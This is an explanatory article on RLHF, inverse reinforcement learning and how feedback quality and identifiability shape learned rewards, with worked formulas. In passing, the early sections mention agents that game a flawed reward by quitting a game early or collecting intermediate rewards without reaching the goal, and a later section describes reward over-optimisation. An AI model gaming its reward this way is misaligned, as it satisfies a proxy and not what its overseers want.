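# Learning goals from human feedback, and how the quality of the feedback changes what is learned

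## How goals are learned from choices and demonstrations

Learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods that infer an AI system's objective from people's judgements and behaviour, instead of requiring designers to write it as a formula. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the objective from records of people doing a task. Both methods estimate what people want, and training then pushes the system to score well on that estimate. Flaws in the feedback can therefore cause flaws in the system's behaviour, though not always the expected ones.

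### Why infer the objective at all

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the field's vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The reward function gives each situation a number, here 1 if the room is within 2° of the target and 0 if it is not. The return is the sum of the rewards over a course of behaviour, so readings of 67, 69 and 71°F earn 0, 1 and 1 and give a return of 2. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the same readings give a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return. The thermostat begins by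 switching at random, and training gradually favours the switching that led to more reward.

Even this one-line reward function is wrong for most households, because it ignores the heating bill and treats 67°F and 40°F as equally bad. An engineer could fix those faults, but for harder tasks nobody knows what the fixes should be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A reward function that is only slightly wrong can also produce unwanted behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and others that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal.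 Most people can still tell a clean table from a dirty one, and learning from feedback relies on that ability.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In the most common procedure an annotator (a person who gives feedback) sees two responses, or two short clips of behaviour, and picks the better one. The pair and its label make up one comparison. Turning such labels into numbers takes an assumption about how choices depend on the true reward, meaning the one that reflects what the person wants. The usual choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

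P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two options have equal rewards, each is chosen with probability one half. As the gap between their rewards widens, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches 1 but never reaches it.

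One can fit the model by hand. Suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and pick A in 80 cases. Write Δ for the gap r(A) − r(B). The likelihood, which is the probability of these labels for a given Δ, is

L(Δ) = σ(Δ)^80 × (1 − σ(Δ))^20

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives 80(1 − σ(Δ)) − 20σ(Δ) = 0, so σ(Δ) = 0.8. The estimated gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With only 100 labels, this estimate is still rough. Its standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.9.

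The labels determine only the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 101.39 and 100, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. The model also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If B in turn beats a third response C in 80 of 100 comparisons, the gap between A and C has to be 2 ln 4 = ln 16, and A should beat C 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. Real annotators' choices may or may not match this prediction.

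In practice, engineers estimate all the gaps at once by training a neural network called a reward model. Lambert describes the standard design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training minimises −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood above. Because the same network scores every response, it can also score text that no annotator has seen.

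To learn from behaviour over time, Christiano and colleagues replaced r(A) with the sum of the rewards over a clip, so that one label affects the learned reward for every moment in the clip. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function.

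### Training a policy on the learned reward

The learned reward now takes the place of a hand-written one. For a language model the state is the prompt and the action is the complete response, so in the simplest set-up each episode is one step long and the return equals the reward. Training samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that scored well. Without a brake, this process drifts into text unlike anything the annotators compared, where the learned reward is largely guesswork and can keep rising while the true reward falls (over-optimisation). The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀:

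maximise the average of r(x, y) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The letters x and y stand for prompt and response, and π is the policy in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as π favours responses that are unlikely under π₀. The optimisation strength η sets how strongly training pushes towards high learned reward. Many authors, including Lambert and Chen and colleagues, write the weight of the penalty as β, which corresponds to 1/η here, but β has a different meaning below.

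The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Chen and colleagues give in their own notation:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model is equally likely to produce the two responses whose rewards differ by ln 4, training at η = 1 multiplies the odds of A by 4. The trained model then gives A 80% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. At η = 2, the odds go up by a factor of 16 and the share reaches 94%. If the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, the shares would be 31% and 64%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and a response that it gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out in Z(x), so this ambiguity in the rewards does no harm at this stage.

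Real models have too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), so training works by sampling. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: r = (1/η) × [ln(π/π₀) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood cancels the Z terms, so engineers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method still assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

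### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function under which the recorded actions are most likely, and it too needs an assumption about people. If demonstrators never erred, a single odd action would rule out every reward function under which that action was a mistake. The standard way around this is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often, but not always:

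P(action a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices follow reward. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β goes to infinity, they stop making mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same rule with two options and β set to 1, so the gap of 1.39 is strictly an estimate of β times the reward gap. For an annotator with β = 2, the same 80 choices out of 100 would imply a reward gap of 0.69.

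In the thermostat example, suppose an engineer wants to learn a resident's target temperature from how the resident uses a manual switch. For simplicity, assume only one decision remains in the evening. Turning the heater on warms the room by 2°F, leaving it off cools the room by 2°F, and the reward depends on the temperature the room reaches. At 67°F the resident turns the heater on. If the target is 70°F, "on" leads to 69°F and a reward of 1, while "off" leads to 65°F and a reward of 0. With β = 1, the probability of "on" is σ(1), or 0.73. If the target is 65°F, the rewards are swapped and the probability is 0.27. One such evening therefore favours the 70°F hypothesis by a factor of about 2.7, and three favour it by about 20. If the resident forgets the switch one evening, the odds are divided by 2.7, which cancels the evidence from one of the other evenings.

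Longer tasks need more computation because Q depends on everything that follows an action. The algorithm has to propose a reward function, work out how a good policy would act under it, compare that behaviour with the records, adjust the reward function and repeat.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions without inferring a goal. From the resident, it learns to turn the heater on at 67°F. In a sunny room that warms by 2° with the heater off and by 6° with it on, the cloned policy overshoots to 73°F. A policy trained on the inferred target and the new room's behaviour leaves the heater off and reaches 69°F. Cloning also tends to reproduce the demonstrator's slips at the rate at which they occurred, whereas a learner that assumes noisy rationality can discount them.

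In principle, inverse reinforcement learning can produce a system that does better than its teacher, but Kaufmann and colleagues list difficulty in outperforming the demonstrator among the method's inherent weaknesses. The method also depends on good demonstrations, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Demonstrations are also generally consistent with more than one reward function, a problem called partial identifiability that better data alone may not solve. People cannot demonstrate some tasks at all, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, and Christiano and colleagues argued for using comparisons in such cases.

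### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Learning from preferences between behaviours developed separately, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups that introduced the idea independently in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human labels nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels, results ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning to failing to clear the first level of one game.

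From 2019 on, researchers applied the procedure to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 established what Lambert calls the canonical recipe, which uses both demonstrations and choices. Engineers first train the model to imitate about 10,000 example answers. They then train a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and train the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

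By 2026, developers also use feedback other than human comparisons. For mathematics and code, they increasingly base reward on automatic checks, such as whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. Labels written by language models are another source, and are far cheaper than human ones. According to the September 2026 revision of Lambert's book, academic studies find that AI and human labels perform comparably, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

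Automatic checks also fail on tasks where nobody can define a correct answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) says it is unclear how to scale supervision up to and past expert level on these "fuzzy" tasks. It proposes having a reward model learn from long comments written by an expert. Reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much less robust. Human judgement is therefore still needed mainly on the tasks where it is hardest to check, which is a reason to be precise about what makes it good.

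### Five things that "feedback quality" can mean

Feedback quality can't be measured on a single scale. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes seven criteria, some of which concern the annotator's experience, such as how much effort an answer takes. Three directly affect the learned reward: informativeness, precision (little random error) and unbiasedness (little systematic error). The list has no separate criteria for coverage or for how well the person fits the assumed model of them, though problems with either can spoil a reward model even when its labels are free of errors.

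A label is informative to the extent that it changes the estimate, so even a correct label can be nearly useless. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a label preferring A raises the estimated gap Δ in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ). This factor is 0.5 when the model scores the two responses equally, but only 0.007 when Δ is already 5. Asking annotators to choose between a sensible answer and gibberish therefore produces accurate labels that barely change the reward model, because it already scores the sensible answer much higher.

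Random error makes answers inconsistent without pushing them in any one direction. Annotators waver when two options are nearly tied, and they also misread, misclick and get tired. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models mislabelled data, in which some labels are flipped, separately from uncertain data, in which either label is almost equally likely. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of wavering. In the worked example, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.25 to 0.025.

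Collecting more labels does not remove a systematic error, because the error is in the same direction every time. Suppose answers A and B are equally good but A is longer, and annotators unknowingly add half a point of reward for the extra length. They will pick A 62% of the time, and a million comparisons will give a very precise estimate of 0.5 for the reward gap, when the true gap is zero. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user among the common biases.

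Studies disagree on whether systematic error does more harm than random error. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that simulated annotators who consistently rated too high or too low did more damage than erratic ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in graded labels did little harm, while random labels gradually reduced accuracy to chance. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. The first measured how well a system predicted the ratings themselves, which a uniform shift distorts directly. The second measured how accurately a system ranked two responses, and a uniform shift can leave their order unchanged.

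Coverage is how much of the behaviour that matters appears in the data. Christiano and colleagues tested its effect by collecting labels only at the start of training, when the agent still played badly. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. This happened because the comparisons contained too little of the play that the agent later discovered. Annotator error played no part, since the labels came from a program that used the true reward.

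The last property is fit, which is whether people choose in the way the learner assumes. A mismatch is called misspecification, and it differs from error. The annotators who favour length fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, since "quality plus half a point for length" is a reward function that explains their labels. Conversely, occasional slips can break the fit even when they are unbiased. Suppose annotators always know the better response but flip one label in ten. A beats B in 90 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 90 of 100. The model then predicts that A will beat C at odds of 81 to 1, but A again wins only 90 of 100. This is why *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes such a teacher as injecting labels that "no reward function can explain".

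Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the choice probability to 0.9 × σ(Δ) + 0.05. Under that assumption, the same 80 choices out of 100 imply σ(Δ) = 0.83 and a gap of ln 5, about 1.61, compared with 1.39 under the plain model.

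## What flawless feedback leaves undetermined

Partial identifiability would remain even if people chose exactly as the learner assumes and answered unlimited questions about every possible behaviour, because different reward functions can lead people to give exactly the same feedback. It gets worse when annotators see only part of the behaviour, or when the learner has to infer people's biases along with their goals, but it does not depend on either.

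### When ambiguity does harm

Some ambiguity does not matter, such as the free constant in the rewards for each prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the feedback that people with that reward would give. Reward functions for which f returns the same feedback form a group. Unlimited data lead the learner to the right group, but its pick within the group depends on the details of the algorithm. The intended use is a second function g, which might return the best policy under a given reward. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

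f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Data that is good enough for one purpose can be too ambiguous for another. If a resident always prefers 70°F to 65°F, the rewards for those temperatures could be 1 and 0 or 100 and 0. Either pair is enough to set the thermostat when heating is free. When heating costs money, the two pairs could lead to different decisions about whether the extra warmth is worth the bill, and the resident's preference doesn't show which pair is right.

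### Three changes that feedback may not reveal

The best-known change is potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later in a course of behaviour. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential of each state on the way is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potentials of the first and last states are left.

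Suppose a robot can go straight to its goal for a reward of 5, or go to a waypoint for 0 and then on to the goal for 6. With γ = 0.9, the detour is better because its return is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the waypoint has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the reward for the first leg of the detour becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for the second becomes 6 − 10 = −4. The return is still 9 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4. A person who demonstrates the task behaves identically under both reward functions, although the reward for reaching the waypoint is 0 in one and 9 in the other.

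Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards in this example gives returns of 10.8 and 10, so the detour is still better. A demonstrator who never errs takes the detour in both cases. A noisily rational one with β = 1 takes it 60% of the time under the original rewards and 69% under the doubled ones, so noisy behaviour reveals the scale if β is known. Scaling does no harm when the aim is to find the single best policy, but it matters when training language models, where doubling the learned reward has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength η.

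Reward can also shift between successor states, the states one action may lead to. Suppose pressing a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability. The button has an expected reward of 5 whether the left door gives 10 and the right gives 0, the reverse, or both give 5. Demonstrators choose whether to press the button but not which door opens, so their behaviour depends only on the average reward.

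### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Under noisy rationality, the frequencies of two actions in the same state satisfy

ln[P(a in s) / P(a′ in s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

The right-hand side contains only a difference. Potential shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in the state, so the difference stays the same and the shaping can't be detected. Economists faced the same problem when inferring people's preferences from a series of decisions, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces their results back to 1993.

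Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations because annotators can judge parts of a course of behaviour that no demonstrator would isolate. In a clip of only the robot's first move, going straight to the goal earns 5 and going to the waypoint earns 0 under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, these moves earn 5 and 9, so annotators who judge by the reward within the clip would usually prefer the waypoint instead. The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues, assuming a known discount factor and, where people's choices are noisy, a known β.

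| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that include every optimal action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and shifts between successor states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible events | Yes |
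| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of behaviour | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for events that never occur | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Always the scale, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |

The guarantee in the first row is weaker than it looks. Perfect demonstrations show which route is best, but not how the others compare. If the robot had a third route, through a flower bed, the records would not show whether it was almost as good as the direct one or far worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that perfect demonstrations cannot in general recover the ranking of policies in any environment larger than one state with two actions. This matters because training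 often stops short of the best policy, and what the system does then depends on how the other policies are ranked.

The third row also describes an unusually favourable case. It assumes that annotators compare clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip, and that they compare each pair often enough to determine the exact probability of each choice. Annotators for language models normally compare only answers to the same prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the responses that the data cover.

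### Why a new environment can expose the ambiguity

All the answers in the last column hold for the environment in which people gave the feedback. Suppose engineers learn the shaped reward from a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9, and it fits every demonstration perfectly. They then use it to train a robot with a discount factor of 0.8. Under the true reward, the detour is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 to this robot, so the direct route, worth 5, is better. Under the shaped reward, the detour is worth 9 − 0.8 × 4 = 5.8, so the robot wrongly takes the detour.

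A change in the effects of actions can do the same. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both functions reverse the signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moves straight up or down. Every action then has the same expected reward under both functions, so no demonstration on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a grid that isn't slippery, where the agent always goes where it intends, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

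In the worst case, a reward function learned from demonstrations can be badly wrong after even a small change in the environment or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measured how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if the new environment differs in even one state, the demonstrations are always compatible with two reward functions that are at the maximum distance of 1 in that environment. The same is true if the discount factor differs at all, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

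This worst case can require unusual reward functions. In the robot example, the shaping shifts the value of the detour by (0.9 − 0.8) × 10 = 1. If the discount factor had changed by only 0.001, the same shift would have needed a potential of 1,000. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose such a function. Skalse and Abate also note that some of their negative results no longer hold if the true reward is known to belong to a restricted class, such as functions that reward only a single transition. The slippery-grid problem cannot arise if reward depends only on the state and the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition under which rewards that depend only on the state are identified up to a constant, which is roughly that actions have enough influence on the next state. Such restrictions help only if they are true of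 what the person wants, which the demonstrations cannot confirm.

Demonstrations from several environments can also narrow the possibilities, since a reward function that leads to the same behavior as the true one on ice may lead to different behavior on dry ground. Combining types of feedback within one environment helps less often. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources of feedback reduce the ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other allows, but found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities.

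The discount factor is a practical worry because people do not seem to discount as most learning algorithms do. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership, where joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 on the day of joining, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Some people would join and never exercise, while others would foresee this and not join.

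Even a learner that knows exactly what kind of person it is watching may not learn enough about the reward to choose the best policy. Skalse and Abate studied people who discount future rewards differently from a system with ordinary exponential discounting. They proved that, in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, such a person's demonstrations leave the reward too ambiguous to find the best policy for the system. Their theorem's only exception is when the person and the system discount the first step equally.

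### How noise can carry information

Error-free comparisons do worst in the table, which is odd if noise is simply a defect. If three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, an annotator who never errs prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. The annotator gives the same answers if the rewards are 0, 9 and 10. But a system might have to choose between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the other two. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the system should take it if the middle outcome is worth 1 but not if it is worth 9. The system can't learn which is true from error-free comparisons between the three outcomes, however many it gets.

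Feedback from noisily rational annotators does settle the question. With β = 0.2, if the middle outcome's reward is 1, they prefer it to the worst outcome σ(0.2) = 55% of the time, and if its reward is 9, they do so σ(1.8) = 86% of the time. The learner can work back from 86% to 1.8, as in the earlier fit, and divide by β to get the reward gap of 9. If β is unknown but the same for every pair, the learner can still recover the ratio between the gaps, here 9 to 1, which is enough to reject the gamble.

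The method fails if β can differ from pair to pair. An 86% preference may come from a gap of 9 and a β of 0.2, or from a gap of 1 between options that the annotator examined more carefully, with a β of 1.8. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate reward from attention and from the options people choose by default, even with a larger reward model or more data of the same kind. A related problem arises if the reward model estimates a separate amount of noise for each response, because multiplying all the rewards and all the noise by 3 leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this with two extra labels per response, each recording whether the response meets a fixed standard.

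How often annotators choose one answer over another may also not measure how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two cases. In one, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives correct health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose correctly nearly every time in both cases because the differences are easy to see, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same large gap, even though the second is far more important.

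The distinction affects which model a developer should prefer, because training trades off performance on some prompts against performance on others. Suppose model A corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, while model B makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 points on each of two other prompts. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm given only which response won can always pick the most preferred model.

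Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators said this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of label used in the test. The annotators also didn't pay any money, so the amounts are only as accurate as their guesses about what they would pay.

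### Judging clips by summed reward or by regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that even if annotators do exactly this, their comparisons can fail to identify the best policy in three situations.

Suppose annotators make no errors, and an agent can take either a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better than the safe one. If a win is worth 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe one is better. Annotators rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss in both cases, so their rankings don't show which action is better. Knox and colleagues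 also gave a proof that does not involve chance. Say an agent can leave a maze at once for a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two steps are better because they total −8. If the reward is −6 each, they total −12, and leaving at once is better. Annotators who compare single steps without error give the same answers in both cases, because they prefer each small step to the immediate exit and rank the small steps equally.

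The second proof, which also applies to noisy annotators, concerns tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it does best by getting there quickly. But if every reward is raised by 2, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. When annotators compare clips of equal length, say three steps each, this change adds 6 to both sums, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The third row of the table still holds because Skalse and colleagues allowed clips of different lengths, where the constant doesn't cancel. In grid-world experiments by Knox and colleagues, reward learning based on summed reward did catastrophically badly on such tasks without a workaround, with both human and simulated preferences.

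In the third situation, each clip is a single step, so comparisons give no information about the discount factor. Engineers could learn the robot's rewards of 5, 0 and 6 exactly and still not know whether to send it straight to the goal, which is best if the discount factor is 0.8, or by the waypoint, which is best if it is 0.9. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model systems learn from single-step comparisons. When the whole answer counts as one step and the episode then ends, there is no later reward to discount, so not knowing the discount factor does no harm. It would matter for a system trained to plan over a long conversation.

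Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

regret = sum over the clip of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q(s, a) has the same meaning as before. The chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁). For example, suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has zero regret. The second leaves the agent seven steps from the goal after it has already taken two, so it will lose at least 9 points in total instead of 5, which is a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that annotators will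 prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

Comparisons based on regret always identify the set of best policies, with or without noise. Clips containing only optimal decisions have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the optimal clips tie for first place in the ranking, and the learner can tell which actions are optimal in each state. But these comparisons do not identify the reward itself, because potential shaping lowers V(s) and Q(s, a) by the same amount and leaves regret unchanged. The learned reward can therefore still mislead in a new environment or with a new discount factor. If people did judge by summed reward, noisy comparisons of clips of varied lengths would reveal more about the reward.

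Which model fits better depends on how people judge behaviour. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the grid involved no chance, so the experiment did not test the regret model's least intuitive prediction. If winning gives a reward of 11 in the risky choice above, the model predicts that annotators will prefer a clip of the gamble to the safe action even when the clip ends in a loss. The model also assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they are not experts in the task. The two models make identical predictions for two complete answers to the same prompt, so the choice of model matters mainly for clips and other unfinished behaviour.

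### Tastes that go together

Pooled comparisons from many people also don't determine how their tastes are related, for instance whether people who like one response tend to like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) modeled each person's rewards for a set of options as a random draw from a normal distribution with unknown averages and correlations. They proved that with three or more options, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choice frequencies.

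In the simplest case, all the options are equally good on average, so every pair splits 50–50 however people's tastes for them are correlated. Suppose the options are two almost identical red buses and a blue one, and half the population prefers red. When people pick the best of the three, about half choose the blue bus and a quarter choose each red one. If tastes for the three buses were unrelated, a third would choose each. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, predicts a third each in both cases, which would put two thirds of the population on red buses.

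Best-of-three choices are enough to recover the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and rises very steeply if some orderings of three options are rare.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method by giving a model one person's ranking of four options and having it predict that person's choice between two others. On simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. A method that tracked each user's ratings reached 78%, so pooling anonymous pairs loses information that other kinds of records can preserve.

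The gains on real data were small. On a set of complete sushi rankings, a model trained on best-of-three choices was 68% accurate, compared with 65% for the same model trained on pairs and 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. On film ratings, best-of-three training did about as well as the standard model. The correlations made more difference in choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi. The standard model picked two kinds of tuna, which largely please the same people. The model trained on best-of-three choices picked one tuna and sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate, and more of the test population found their favourite on that menu.

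## How much an answer tells, and which questions to ask

Human feedback is always limited. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected labels on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and an expert can need to think carefully to compare two answers to a medical question. When labels are scarce, it matters how much each one adds to the estimate of the goal and which questions the learner asks.

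### The information in one comparison

As in the earlier Bradley–Terry fit, a label preferring A pushes the estimated gap Δ up in proportion to 1 − p, where p = σ(Δ) is the probability of that label, and one preferring B pushes it down in proportion to p. The average squared push is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the Fisher information of the comparison. It adds up over independent labels, so after n labels the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The table shows how many comparisons it takes to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

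| Chance of preferring A | Reward gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 625 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | about 1,100 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | about 10,000 |

In the last row, almost every label is the same, so the estimate depends on counting the exceptions. About 10,000 comparisons yield 100 exceptions, which is enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%.

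An engineer who only wants to know which response is better doesn't need such precision. In the last row, a single label is right 99% of the time. But if annotators prefer A only 55% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them still picks B about 16% of the time. Near-ties therefore give the most information per label about the size of the gap, but need the most labels to establish which response is better.

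### Why coverage matters as well as the count

A reward model has to learn about many features of a response at once. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, analyse the last layer of the network, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The information about the weights is a matrix:

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

Here dᵢ lists the differences between the two responses' features in comparison i, and dᵢdᵢᵀ is the table of all their pairwise products. Inverting the matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights.

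Suppose the features are accuracy and length, one answer is ahead by one unit of both in each of 400 comparisons, and the weights are small enough that annotators split almost evenly. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward for accuracy alone fits them as well as a reward for length alone, and another 10,000 comparisons of the same kind would not help distinguish the two. The standard error of each weight is 0.32 if the more accurate answer is the shorter one in just ten of the 400 comparisons, and 0.1 if it is shorter in half of them.

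Pairs that differ more in a feature reveal more about its weight, up to a point. With a single feature of weight 1, a pair that differs by d provides d² × p(1 − p) of information, where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the better response. This is largest when d is about 2.4, where annotators prefer the better response 92% of the time. Beyond that, the answer is so predictable that it reveals less. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend pairs with moderate reward differences, and they point out that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability.

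Their preferred method is D-optimal design, a classical rule for choosing the set of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero when the labels leave some combination of weights undetermined. In the example, it is 0 if accuracy and length always go together, 975 with ten exceptions, and 10,000 with 200 exceptions. The calculation depends on the probabilities pᵢ, which are functions of the unknown weights, so engineers use the current estimates and recalculate after each batch of labels.

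### Choosing questions by expected information gain

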